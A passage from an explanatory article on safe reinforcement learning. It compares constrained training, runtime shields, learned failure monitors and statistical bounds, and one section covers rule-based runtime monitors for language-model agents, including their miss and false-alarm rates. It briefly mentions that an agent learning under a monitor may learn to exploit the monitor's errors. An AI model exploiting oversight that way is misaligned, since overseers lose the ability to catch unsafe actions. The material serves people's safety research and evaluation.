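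The greatest advantage of constrained training is that it needs no model. The price is that the agent has to find out what is unsafe by doing it. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, calculate how many samples are enough to learn a policy that is within $\epsilon$ of both the best reward and the cost budgets, with probability $1 - \delta$:

$$\frac{256}{\epsilon^2}\,|S|^2\,|A|\,H^3\,\log\frac{12(N_c+2)\,|S|\,|A|\,H}{\delta}.$$

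$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the episode length and $N_c$ is the number of constraints. For the slippery-floor robot, with 40 states, three actions, 10-step episodes, one constraint, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives about 1.9 trillion samples. This is a worst-case figure, and practical algorithms use far fewer samples, but without the guarantee. Adding 100 constraints would raise the total by only 23%.

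Constrained training also takes a lot of tuning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) compares its shield with a fixed penalty and a Lagrangian method. To make the comparison fair, the paper tests six fixed penalties and a range of budgets and step sizes for the Lagrangian method. It then uses the penalty with the fewest violations and, for the Lagrangian method, the settings with the fewest violations among those that solved the task.

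A change in the environment can undermine either approach. A constrained policy met its safety limit in the situations it trained on, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will elsewhere. A runtime check fails if its model no longer matches the environment, as when the electric car's filter received the wrong friction estimate. But designers can often correct one number in a model much faster than they can retrain an agent.

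### Head-to-head experiments

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison. In its game, two simulated four-legged robots each try to be first to reach the other's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second, asymmetric version, one robot attacks and the other defends.

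Wu and colleagues first trained a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with this filter switched on. For comparison, they trained agents with CPO, with a Lagrangian method, with a fixed penalty, and by ending the episode at each violation. They tested each comparison agent without the filter and again with the filter added after training. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is with the filter. All figures are percentages averaged over five training runs.

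| Training method | Wins, symmetric | Safe games, symmetric | Wins, asymmetric | Safe games, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |
| Lagrangian | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |
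| With the filter on | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |

Adding the filter after training made most agents much safer but did little to improve their play. In the asymmetric game, it lowered the win rates of three of the four agents by 10 to 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak play to repeated interventions, since an agent trained without the filter keeps proposing actions that the filter rejects. Training with the filter avoided this problem, but about one game in ten still ended in a violation because the filter is a learned approximation.

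The researchers also tested the unfiltered baselines and their own filtered agent on a real robot against a human, with ten trials in each role. The filtered robot succeeded in 70% of trials in both roles, and was safe in 80% when attacking and 90% when defending. The CPO robot committed a violation in every attack. It was safe in every defence, but only because it wandered across the field without challenging the human. The agent trained by ending episodes came closest to the filtered one, with 50% and 60% success, but ten trials per role are too few to tell whether the two really differ.

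Constrained agents can earn more reward than shielded ones if some violations are acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) tests a shield that learns its model from data. In 7 of 10 cases, the shielded agent earned the highest average reward among the methods that aim to rule out violations completely. CPO and the Lagrangian method often earned more, as in a cart-pole task and an obstacle task, but violated the constraint. The shield also let some violations through early in training, while its model was still poor. Where the check is reliable, the difference in reward can disappear. In the Safety Gymnasium tests of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, agents whose filter simulated its fallback earned at least as much as CPO agents.

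Adding a check after training doesn't always hurt performance. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) adds a filter to robot policies already trained to follow instructions using camera images. The filter used an exact simulator to predict the outcome of each action, which is the best case for any check. It increased the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across eight combinations of policy and benchmark. In three of these, all with the same policy, the success rate changed by less than three percentage points. The results may differ from those in the football-like game because an opponent can exploit a robot that keeps getting interrupted, which isn't a risk when the robot is handling objects on a table.

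### Spending a cost budget during operation

A runtime check can also enforce a cumulative budget directly. The risk-budget method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does this for the probability of failure. *ProSh* (2025) does it for expected cost, though how well depends on the accuracy of a learned cost estimate. On a simulated running task, ProSh stayed within budget while CPO didn't, and the two got similar reward. On a harder navigation task, only PPO-Saute was safe, and it got very little reward.

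The Constraint Projection Safety Shield is a simpler combination. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides the remaining budget by the remaining steps to get a limit for each action:

$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t}\; g_t.$$

$B$ is the budget for the episode, $C_t$ the cost so far and $T$ the number of steps. The published formula also adds a tiny number to the denominator. The factor $g_t$ is between 0 and 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or changing quickly. The agent may take the proposed action if its estimated cost is at most $\tau_t$; otherwise, the shield substitutes a fallback.

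With a budget of 2 for 10 steps and $g_t = 1$, the first action may cost up to 0.2. If the agent incurs no cost for five steps, the limit rises to 0.4. Tomashevskiy proves that the total cost stays within the budget if the limits add up to no more than the budget. But the limits can add up to more, because unused budget raises later ones. For an agent that never incurs any cost, they sum to about 5.9. The total cost still stays within the budget, because no action may cost more than the budget that remains.

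This holds in every episode, so it is stronger than a budget on average cost. It requires an accurate cost estimate for each action and, at every step, a fallback that costs no more than the limit. The rule depends only on the cost of the current action, so it can't ensure that such a fallback will exist at the next step. The growing limits are another weakness. If a crash counted as a cost of 1, the shield would allow an agent that had saved its whole budget of 2 to crash in either of the last two steps.

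Tomashevskiy measured cost by how close the car came to other vehicles or the edge of the road, and tested the shield in four simulated driving environments with steady and changing traffic.

| Environment | Collision rate without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.1119 | 0.0120 |
| Highway | 0.0855 | 0.0051 |
| Intersection | 0.0450 | 0.0073 |
| Racetrack | 0.0863 | 0.0032 |
| Mean | 0.0822 | 0.0069 |

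The mean fell by 91.6%, but the only baseline was the same agent with no shield. The experiment can't show that tracking the budget helped, because it didn't include a shield with a fixed limit. When traffic changed the most in the merging task, the rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198, well within the variation between runs. The reported measures cover collisions and distances but not reward.

### Whether agents come to depend on the check

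In the *Snake* experiments, most agents trained with a shield collided more often after it was removed than agents that never had one. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found in *Safety Filtering While Training* that this dependence can be much more extreme, and that designers can reduce it. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. Some agents trained with a predictive safety filter and received a penalty proportional to the square of each correction. Others trained without the filter, with or without a penalty for violations. The highest possible return was 250.

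| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

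With a small penalty, the agent relied so heavily on the filter that it could hardly follow the path alone. With a penalty of 10 or more, it flew equally well on average with and without the filter. The agents trained without a filter earned lower returns when the researchers added one, partly because it stopped them from taking shortcuts across the limits. The best agent trained with the filter beat the best one trained without it by only 2% when both flew with the filter, which is less than the variation between runs. The filter made a much larger difference to the number of violations during training. The few that remained occurred because the researchers had softened limits so that the filter's problem always had a solution. CPO didn't learn the task at all.

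Training with the filter took about five times as long per step but needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200, so it took roughly twice as long overall in simulation. Needing fewer steps would matter more on a physical drone, where each flight takes real time and a crash can destroy the machine.

An agent's dependence on a runtime check can also be useful. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the agent chooses a control command and how long to hold it before deciding again. Agents trained with a runtime check learned to hold commands for longer, and agents without one used 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode. A reward designed to encourage stability didn't produce the same behaviour on its own.

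*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) proposes using a shield early in training and lifting it gradually as the agent learns to satisfy the constraints itself. The drone experiments give some support to using a shield early. Larger correction penalties reduced the number of violations after the filter was removed, but every agent still committed some, including those that flew just as well without it.

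## Monitors learned from past failures

Many systems are too complicated to model reliably what affects their safety, but their developers usually have records from testing, including episodes that ended badly. A monitor can learn from these records to recognise when an episode is heading for failure, so that a fallback can take over in time.

### Predicting failure from the agent's own estimates

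Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, describe such a monitor for agents trained with Q-learning. These agents estimate a Q-value for every action they could take, which is the total reward they expect to collect after taking it. SMARLA uses only the Q-values, so it needs no access to the inside of the agent's neural network. It works like this:

1. The developers run the trained agent many times and label each episode safe or unsafe.
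2. A program groups similar states. It divides each Q-value by a chosen width $d$ and rounds up, and two states belong to the same group if the results match for every action. With $d = 0.2$ and two actions, the values (0.93, 0.45) and (0.87, 0.51) both become (5, 3), while (0.87, 0.65) becomes (5, 4) and belongs to another group.
3. The program describes each episode by a list with a 1 for every group the agent visited and a 0 for every other group.
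4. It trains a random forest on these lists. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the episodes. The average of their predictions is the estimated probability of a violation.
5. During operation, the monitor updates the list after every step and calculates a new probability, with a 95% confidence interval of $\bar{X} \pm 1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Here $\bar{X}$ is the average prediction of the $m$ trees and $\sigma$ their standard deviation.
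6. The monitor raises the alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%.

For example, if 100 trees give an average of 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.52 and the monitor raises the alarm. A rule based on the average or on the lower end would not raise it without more evidence.

Adding trees narrows the interval even if the developers collect no new episodes, so it mostly shows how precisely the forest has computed its own average. It's better to treat the choice among the upper end, the average and the lower end as a way of adjusting the threshold than as a statement about the true risk.

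Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on three simulated tasks, with 1,000 episodes of each. A violation meant that a cart balancing a pole moved too far from the centre, that a car in a valley crossed the left border, or that a car on a highway hit another vehicle. The last column shows the average number of steps between the alarm and the violation.

| Task | Unsafe episodes | Predicted | False alarms | Warning |
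|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 99 | 99 | 11 | 104 steps |
| Car in a valley | 132 | 132 | 2 | 74 steps |
| Highway | 59 | 40 | 46 | 3 steps |

The highway result is much weaker than the other two. There were 46 false alarms and only 59 unsafe episodes, so more than 40% of the alarms must have been false. The reported precision is still about 97% because it is an average weighted towards the larger class, and 94% of the episodes were safe. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have classified 94% of the episodes correctly.

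Using the lower end of the interval removed all 11 false alarms for the cart but shortened the average warning from 104 steps to 83. On the highway, it removed only 8 of the 46 false alarms.

Each prediction took a few milliseconds. The researchers let every episode continue after the alarm, so the experiments measured how well SMARLA predicts violations, not how many a fallback would have prevented. SMARLA also relies on the agent's Q-values, so if the agent mistakenly assigns the same values to a dangerous state and a safe one, the monitor puts both in the same group. Further training changes the Q-values, so the developers would have to rebuild the monitor after each update, which isn't necessary with an ordinary shield.

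### Inputs unlike the training data

A monitor can also work without examples of failure, by measuring how far the current input is from the data the system trained on. Zolfagharian and colleagues review two ways to do this. One records the range of values that each monitored neuron produced during training and raises an alarm when a value falls outside its range. If a neuron stayed between 0.1 and 0.8 in training, a value of 1.3 counts as novel. The other uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress images and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs unfamiliar images much less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error suggests novelty. One monitor for self-driving cars that used this error identified 77% of safety violations up to six seconds in advance.

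However, a novelty detector may flag something harmless, such as an unfamiliar billboard, and miss danger on a road the agent has driven many times. SMARLA's highway agent crashed in the same simulator it had trained in, where such a detector might well have found nothing unusual.

### Simulating the future in a learned model

If the agent has learned a model of its environment, a monitor can use that model to simulate what might happen next. For agents that learn from images, the model usually compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) summarises the first method of this kind, latent shielding, which runs the agent's current policy in the learned model many times and intervenes if the estimated risk is above a threshold.

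Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the lookahead and derived probability bounds. People label states as safe or unsafe, and the model learns to predict those labels along with everything else. At each decision, the check simulates 512 futures that start with the proposed action and continue with the agent's policy for 15 steps. A separate network estimates the danger after that, up to step 30. The check then accepts the action if

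$$\tilde{\mu} \geq 1 - \Delta + \epsilon,$$

where $\tilde{\mu}$ is the share of simulated futures without a violation, $\Delta$ is the risk limit and $\epsilon$ allows for error in the estimate. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.09$, at least 99% of the futures must be safe, so the check tolerates 5 bad ones out of 512. If there are more, a fallback policy trained only to avoid violations chooses the action.

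If the model were exact, the number of futures needed to estimate the probability to within $\epsilon$, at a confidence level of $1-\delta$, would be

$$m \geq \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

The bound requires four times as many futures for a learned model as for an exact one, because half of $\epsilon$ has to cover the learned model's own errors. With $\epsilon = 0.09$ and a confidence level of 95%, an exact model needs 228 futures and a learned one needs 911. The 512 futures used in the experiments give a confidence level of only about 75% for a learned model.

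More futures can't correct a wrong model, so the bound also limits the model's error. In every state, the total variation distance between the predicted and the true next state must be small. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Errors can add up over the $n$ steps of lookahead and may use only half of $\epsilon$, so the limit is $\epsilon/(2n)$, or 0.0015 for 30 steps. (The published theorem has $\epsilon/n$, which is right if the distance is the sum of all the differences in probability.)

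For a small model stored as a table, the agent can meet this condition by trying every action often enough. The slippery-floor robot would have to try each action about 1.5 billion times in each of its 40 states, by Goodall and Belardinelli's formula. If the designers know that an action has only two possible outcomes, sliding or not, a few million tries are enough. For a neural network that learns from images, training reduces the error but doesn't show that the error is below the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training, when the agent is still learning the model and the fallback.

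The check was tested on five Atari games, with one training run of 10 million decisions for each method. The table shows the number of violations during training.

| Game | No safety method | Lagrangian method | Simulated futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
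| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

Violations fell by 21% to 97% compared with the same agent without a safety method, and the best scores were about as high or higher. But tens of thousands of violations remained in most games. In *Enduro*, a different learning algorithm with no safety method had only 108,000 violations.

Unlike Bastani's check, this one simulates the agent's own policy rather than the fallback, so when it refuses an action, there is no evidence that the fallback can still prevent the violation.

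### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one episode in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of dangerous episodes and falsely flags 2% of the others. In 1,000 episodes it raises 0.95 real alarms and 0.02 × 999 = 19.98 false ones on average. That makes about 21 alarms, of which about one is real. In general, if a share $p$ of episodes is dangerous, $c$ is the share of those that the monitor catches and $f$ is the share of safe episodes that it flags,

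$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,f}.$$

With these numbers, it comes to 4.5%. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one safe episode in 1,000.

Test results can hide this problem because researchers usually test monitors on data with many failures. In SMARLA's tests, between 6% and 13% of episodes were unsafe. For the cart, 90% of the alarms were real. If only one episode in 1,000 were unsafe and the monitor had the same detection and false-alarm rates, that figure would drop to about 8%.

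False alarms also accumulate within an episode if the monitor makes a new decision at every step. If the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would cause at least one false alarm in 18% of safe 200-step episodes.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Let $q$ be the probability that the current episode will end in failure, given everything the monitor has observed. Let $M$ be the cost of a failure, $S$ the cost of stopping, and $r$ the probability that stopping prevents the failure. Continuing costs $qM$ on average, while stopping costs $S + q(1-r)M$. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

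$$q > \frac{S}{rM}.$$

Suppose that stopping always prevents a failure, and that each stop causes a loss of 100 while each failure causes a loss of 100,000. The system should then stop whenever the probability of failure is above 0.1%. When the monitor in the example raises an alarm, that probability is 4.5%, so the system should stop. In 1,000 episodes, the 21 stops cause a total loss of about 2,100 and prevent losses of 95,000. If each stop instead causes a loss of 10,000, the threshold rises to 10%. Stopping at every alarm would then lose about 209,000 to prevent the same 95,000, so the system would do better without the monitor.

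SMARLA's threshold of 50% gave the best balance between false alarms and missed violations in its tests. That threshold would make sense if a failure were only twice as bad as a stop, but most collisions are much worse than that. Zolfagharian and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold separately for each application. The estimated harm of a stop should also include the risk that users switch the system off.

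The rule requires $q$ to be a real probability, and a monitor's score often isn't one. For example, 10% of the training episodes might be unsafe, but only 0.1% of those in operation. If the score was accurate for the training data and unsafe episodes look the same in both settings, a score of 50% then corresponds to a probability of about 0.9% in operation. Designers can correct for a known difference like this one, or calibrate the scores on new data, for example with conformal prediction.

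### Rules for language-model agents

Agents built on large language models follow written instructions to run code, send payments and change databases. Nobody can list all the states such an agent might encounter, so developers often write rules about individual actions instead. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives these rules a common format, in which each rule specifies an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or tell the language model which rule it broke and let it try again.

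Checking the conditions took 2.83 ms on average for an agent that writes code, whose tasks took 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 ms for a simulated household robot, whose tasks took 9.8 seconds. With the rules in place, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions in ten categories, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The coding agent wrote 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333. Most of the unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless.

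The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. In *AutoSpec*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later tested expert-written AgentSpec rules on a mix of safe and unsafe behaviour and got much worse results. The coding rules missed one of 38 unsafe runs but raised 31 false alarms, so only 54% of their alarms were real. The household rules raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs. The safe coding runs deliberately resembled the unsafe ones, so ordinary work would probably cause fewer false alarms.

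AutoSpec revises the rules based on their mistakes. It can add an exception after a false alarm, for example to let the agent delete temporary files. It can also add a condition when the rules miss a danger, such as reading a password and then contacting an outside server. A logic program searches for the few conditions that best separate the missed dangers from the false alarms, and AutoSpec keeps a revision only if it improves the rules' overall accuracy. The revised coding rules had two false alarms and no misses. The household rules had four false alarms and three misses, but this test covered every unsafe run in the data set, so it seems to have included runs that AutoSpec had learned from.

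Rules also transfer badly between settings. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentSpec rules written for one set of tools caught almost nothing when applied to another. More general rules can raise many false alarms. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), generic monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks in a replay of recorded runs, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 were a successful attack, only about one alarm in 400 would be real.

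### Predicting violations before a rule applies

A rule that checks only the current action may apply too late. If a household robot turns on the stove and leaves the kitchen, each action is acceptable until the stove has been unattended for too long. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; originally called Pro2Guard) estimates the risk earlier. It describes each state by a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then estimates the probability of moving from one state to another by counting how often the agent did so in recorded runs. The monitor uses these estimates to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if this is below a threshold $\theta$. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the language model's instructions.

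| Response in the household tasks | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.3$ | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.7$ | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent preserved far more of its usefulness than stopping it did, but left more than five times as many unsafe runs at the same threshold. With probabilities calculated in advance, each check took less than 50 ms.

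The researchers also tested the monitor on a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. At $\theta = 0.3$ it raised no alarms on safe drives and predicted the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios, up to 15.84 seconds ahead, but in three of them the warning came less than a second ahead. At $\theta = 0.7$ the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also flagged every safe drive, so an alarm at that setting didn't help distinguish dangerous drives from safe ones.

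ProbGuard's statistical guarantee holds if it learns from enough runs. To keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, it would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks, and between 185 and 1,016 for the driving scenarios. The experiments used 30 for each, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen conditions capture everything in the agent's history that affects what it does next.

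### Checking a plan before acting

*Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) combines runtime rules with a plan that is verified in advance. A language model writes the plan in a formal language, and a program checks that every possible path through it obeys the rules. If the plan fails this check, the model gets up to eight attempts to repair it. While the agent runs, a monitor still checks each action, and when it blocks one, the agent uses the plan to find what to do instead. *Soteria* can also require later actions, such as reading a file back after writing it, which a rule that only blocks actions can't enforce.

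He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks, including airline and retail customer service. Soteria never violated the formal rules, while AgentSpec violated at least one in 7% to 53.5% of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for AgentSpec, but cost $0.80 per task instead of $0.34.

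The absence of violations is less impressive than the higher success rate, because Soteria's monitor blocks any action that would break one of its formal rules. A score of zero mainly shows that the software works, and the rules could still misstate the airline's policy. He and colleagues needed a few hours per benchmark to write and check 24 to 41 rules, and corrected some of them while reviewing the results.

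Checks on single actions don't always help. On the benchmark that the airline and retail tasks come from, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that checks placed just before an agent commits an action had no significant effect.

### When an imperfect monitor is worth using

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, considers runtime monitors the most practical protection for language-model agents, but notes that their guarantees cover only one step or a short period. A rule-based monitor can guarantee that no action matching one of its rules gets through, while a monitor trained on past episodes can guarantee only an error rate, which holds only for episodes like those it was tested on and for the version of the agent that produced them. An agent that keeps learning while monitored may also learn to exploit the monitor's errors.

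That can still be much better than nothing. Let $h$ be the probability that a needless intervention itself causes a failure, for instance because a car behind can't brake in time. The share of episodes that end in failure is then

$$p\,(1 - c\,r) + (1-p)\,f\,h.$$

In the example with one dangerous episode in 1,000, suppose the fallback works 90% of the time and a needless intervention causes a failure 1% of the time. The failure rate drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.35 in 1,000. If needless interventions caused failures more than 4.3% of the time, the monitor would cause more failures than it prevented. Even a mediocre monitor may help a robot that can stand still, because a false alarm does little harm. A car on a motorway needs a much better monitor because a needless intervention there is more likely to cause a failure.

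Training the monitor also requires examples of failures. SMARLA's training data contained between 215 and 279 unsafe episodes per task. If failures occurred once in 1,000 episodes, collecting 215 of them would take about 215,000 episodes. Developers can run that many in a simulator but not with real cars, and failures on the road may look different from the simulated ones used to train the monitor.

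## Estimating the bounds from data

Every check described so far depends on numbers, such as a robot's braking power or the probability that it slides. Designers usually measure these, and a measurement from limited data can be too optimistic. An action that fails 3% of the time has a 4.8% chance of showing no failures in 100 trials. Among 1,000 such actions, about 48 would appear safe, and a shield that used the measured rates without adjustment would let the agent take them freely. The check therefore needs a limit that allows for an unrepresentative sample.

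### From counts to an interval

For a probability, the usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Suppose a robot slid $k$ times in $N$ trials of the same action in the same state. The upper limit is the slide probability at which $k$ or fewer slides would have had only a 2.5% chance of happening. The lower limit is the one at which $k$ or more would have had only a 2.5% chance. Together they form a two-sided 95% interval. In general, for a permitted error probability $\tau$,

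$$\text{lower} = B^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\tau}{2};\, k,\, N-k+1\right), \qquad \text{upper} = B^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\tau}{2};\, k+1,\, N-k\right),$$

where $B^{-1}(q; a, b)$ is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $q$. The lower limit is 0 if the robot never slid, and the upper limit is 1 if it always did. Five slides in 100 trials give an interval from 1.6% to 11.3%.

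With no slides, the upper limit simplifies to $1 - (\tau/2)^{1/N}$. For 100 trials and $\tau = 0.05$, this is about 3.6%.

The confidence level describes the procedure for computing the interval. If many teams each ran 100 trials on the same floor, at least 95% of them would get an interval that contains the true probability. The other teams would get a wrong interval and couldn't tell from their own data. A guarantee based on data therefore has two probabilities, as in "with 95% confidence, the risk of a crash is at most 1%".

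A shield needs all the intervals in its model to be right. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. With 1,000 transitions, an error probability of at most 0.05/1,000, or 0.005%, per interval guarantees 95% confidence overall. The table shows the upper limit for a transition that never occurred.

| Trials of the action | One transition, 95% | 1,000 transitions, 95% overall |
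|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | 0.106% |

Covering 1,000 transitions instead of one raises the limit less than threefold, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of $\tau$. But lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials, and an upper limit of one in a million takes about 3.7 million trials without a failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in estimating how often a language model produces harmful text. If harmful outputs are rare, getting a lower limit above zero takes an enormous number of samples.

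### Transitions that never occurred

The upper limit on the probability of a transition the designers haven't seen stays above zero, however many trials they run. If they know nothing else about the environment, the shield has to allow for any action leading to any state, including a crash. After 10,000 trials of each action, the crash risk even for a robot standing still could be as high as 0.1% per step, or about 10% over 100 steps. Over an unlimited period, the worst-case risk approaches 100%, so the shield couldn't approve any action.

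The designers need to add some knowledge of their own. They may know which transitions are possible, for example because a robot can't jump over a wall. Otherwise they can assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$. Suppose that braking has produced two outcomes, and that the lower limits of their probabilities add up to 98%. At most 2% is left for anything else, so if $p_{\min}$ is 3%, there is no third outcome. But the data can't confirm $p_{\min}$. A brake failure with a probability of one in a million has about a 99% chance of never occurring in 10,000 trials.

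Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) need a similar assumption in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, where an agent must be safe at every step while it learns. Their algorithm is given in advance the set of states that can follow each action, but not their probabilities. If the set omitted an unsafe state, the agent could end up there, and if it wrongly included one, the agent might never try an action that belongs to the best policy. They also assume that the agent starts with one behaviour known to be safe, because otherwise nothing could protect the first episode.

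### Robust shielding

Robust shielding, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, builds a check from such intervals. It replaces the ordinary MDP with a robust MDP, which has a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible probability distributions for each state and action. Here, the set contains every distribution whose probabilities all lie within their intervals. The method assumes that an opponent picks the distribution from this set, much as the classical shield assumes that an opponent picks the outcome.

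The computer first calculates $\beta(s)$, the lowest risk of failure the agent can be sure of achieving from state $s$. It is 1 in a failure state, and elsewhere

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\beta(s').$$

The program repeats this calculation until the values settle. It can find the worst distribution by giving every next state its lower limit, then assigning the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits.

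The agent then divides up a risk budget, as in the same group's method for known probabilities. The difference is that the budgets $v(s')$ for the next states, each at least $\beta(s')$, must average no more than the current budget $y$ even under the worst distribution:

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} P(s')\,v(s') \;\leq\; y.$$

The trip with two junctions shows how the amount of data affects this test. With known risks of 10% for each shortcut and for the final stretch, the robot could take one shortcut and stay within its 20% limit. If the designers instead estimate these risks from 1,000 trials of each risky stretch, and the robot crashes in 10% of them, the upper limit for each stretch is about 12.5% at 95% confidence overall. One shortcut could then bring the total risk to as much as $1 - 0.875^2$, or 23.4%, so the shield allows only detours. With 20,000 trials of each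 stretch and the same crash rate, the upper limit drops to about 10.5% and the total to 19.9%, so the shield allows one shortcut.

The soundness theorem says that if the true probabilities lie in the sets, every policy that follows the shield's rules stays within the risk limit. The idea of the proof is short:

1. The budget starts at the risk limit.
2. After each permitted action, the expected budget is no higher than before, whichever distribution in the set is the true one.
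3. A failure state always has a budget of 1. The probability of failure therefore can't exceed the expected budget, which never rises above the risk limit.

The agent also always has a permitted action, because the shield always allows the action that achieves $\beta$. The theorem holds with the same confidence as the intervals. If they are all correct with a probability of at least 95%, the shield works throughout training and operation with a probability of at least 95%.

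Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, when $\beta$ is exact, the shield allows every policy that is safe under all distributions in the sets. As the sets shrink with more data, the best reward achievable under the shield approaches that of the best truly safe policy.

The experiments used two versions each of three environments: a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and *Pac-Man*. In *Pac-Man*, the shield's model left out the coins, which reduced it to 4,624 states. The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state and set the overall confidence at 95%. They compared four shields. One used the exact probabilities, and one treated the measured frequencies as exact. The other two used intervals, one with the possible transitions known in advance and the other with only $p_{\min}$ known.

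The shields based on measured frequencies often missed the required level of safety at small and moderate sample sizes, although their agents tended to earn high rewards. The interval shields met the requirement throughout. With little data, they were far safer than necessary and their agents earned less. In the slippery version of *Pac-Man*, the researchers couldn't build interval shields from so little data, because even the most cautious behaviour might have failed the requirement. With more data, agents using interval shields earned nearly as much as those using the shield with exact probabilities.

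The theorem gives stronger evidence than the test episodes that the agent stays within the strictest limits. Each evaluation used 15 episodes. Even if none had a violation, the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate would extend to 22%, and one of the grid-world tasks allowed violations in only 1% of episodes. The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including dangerous ones, so the researchers collected them in a simulator.

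### Error bars for continuous systems

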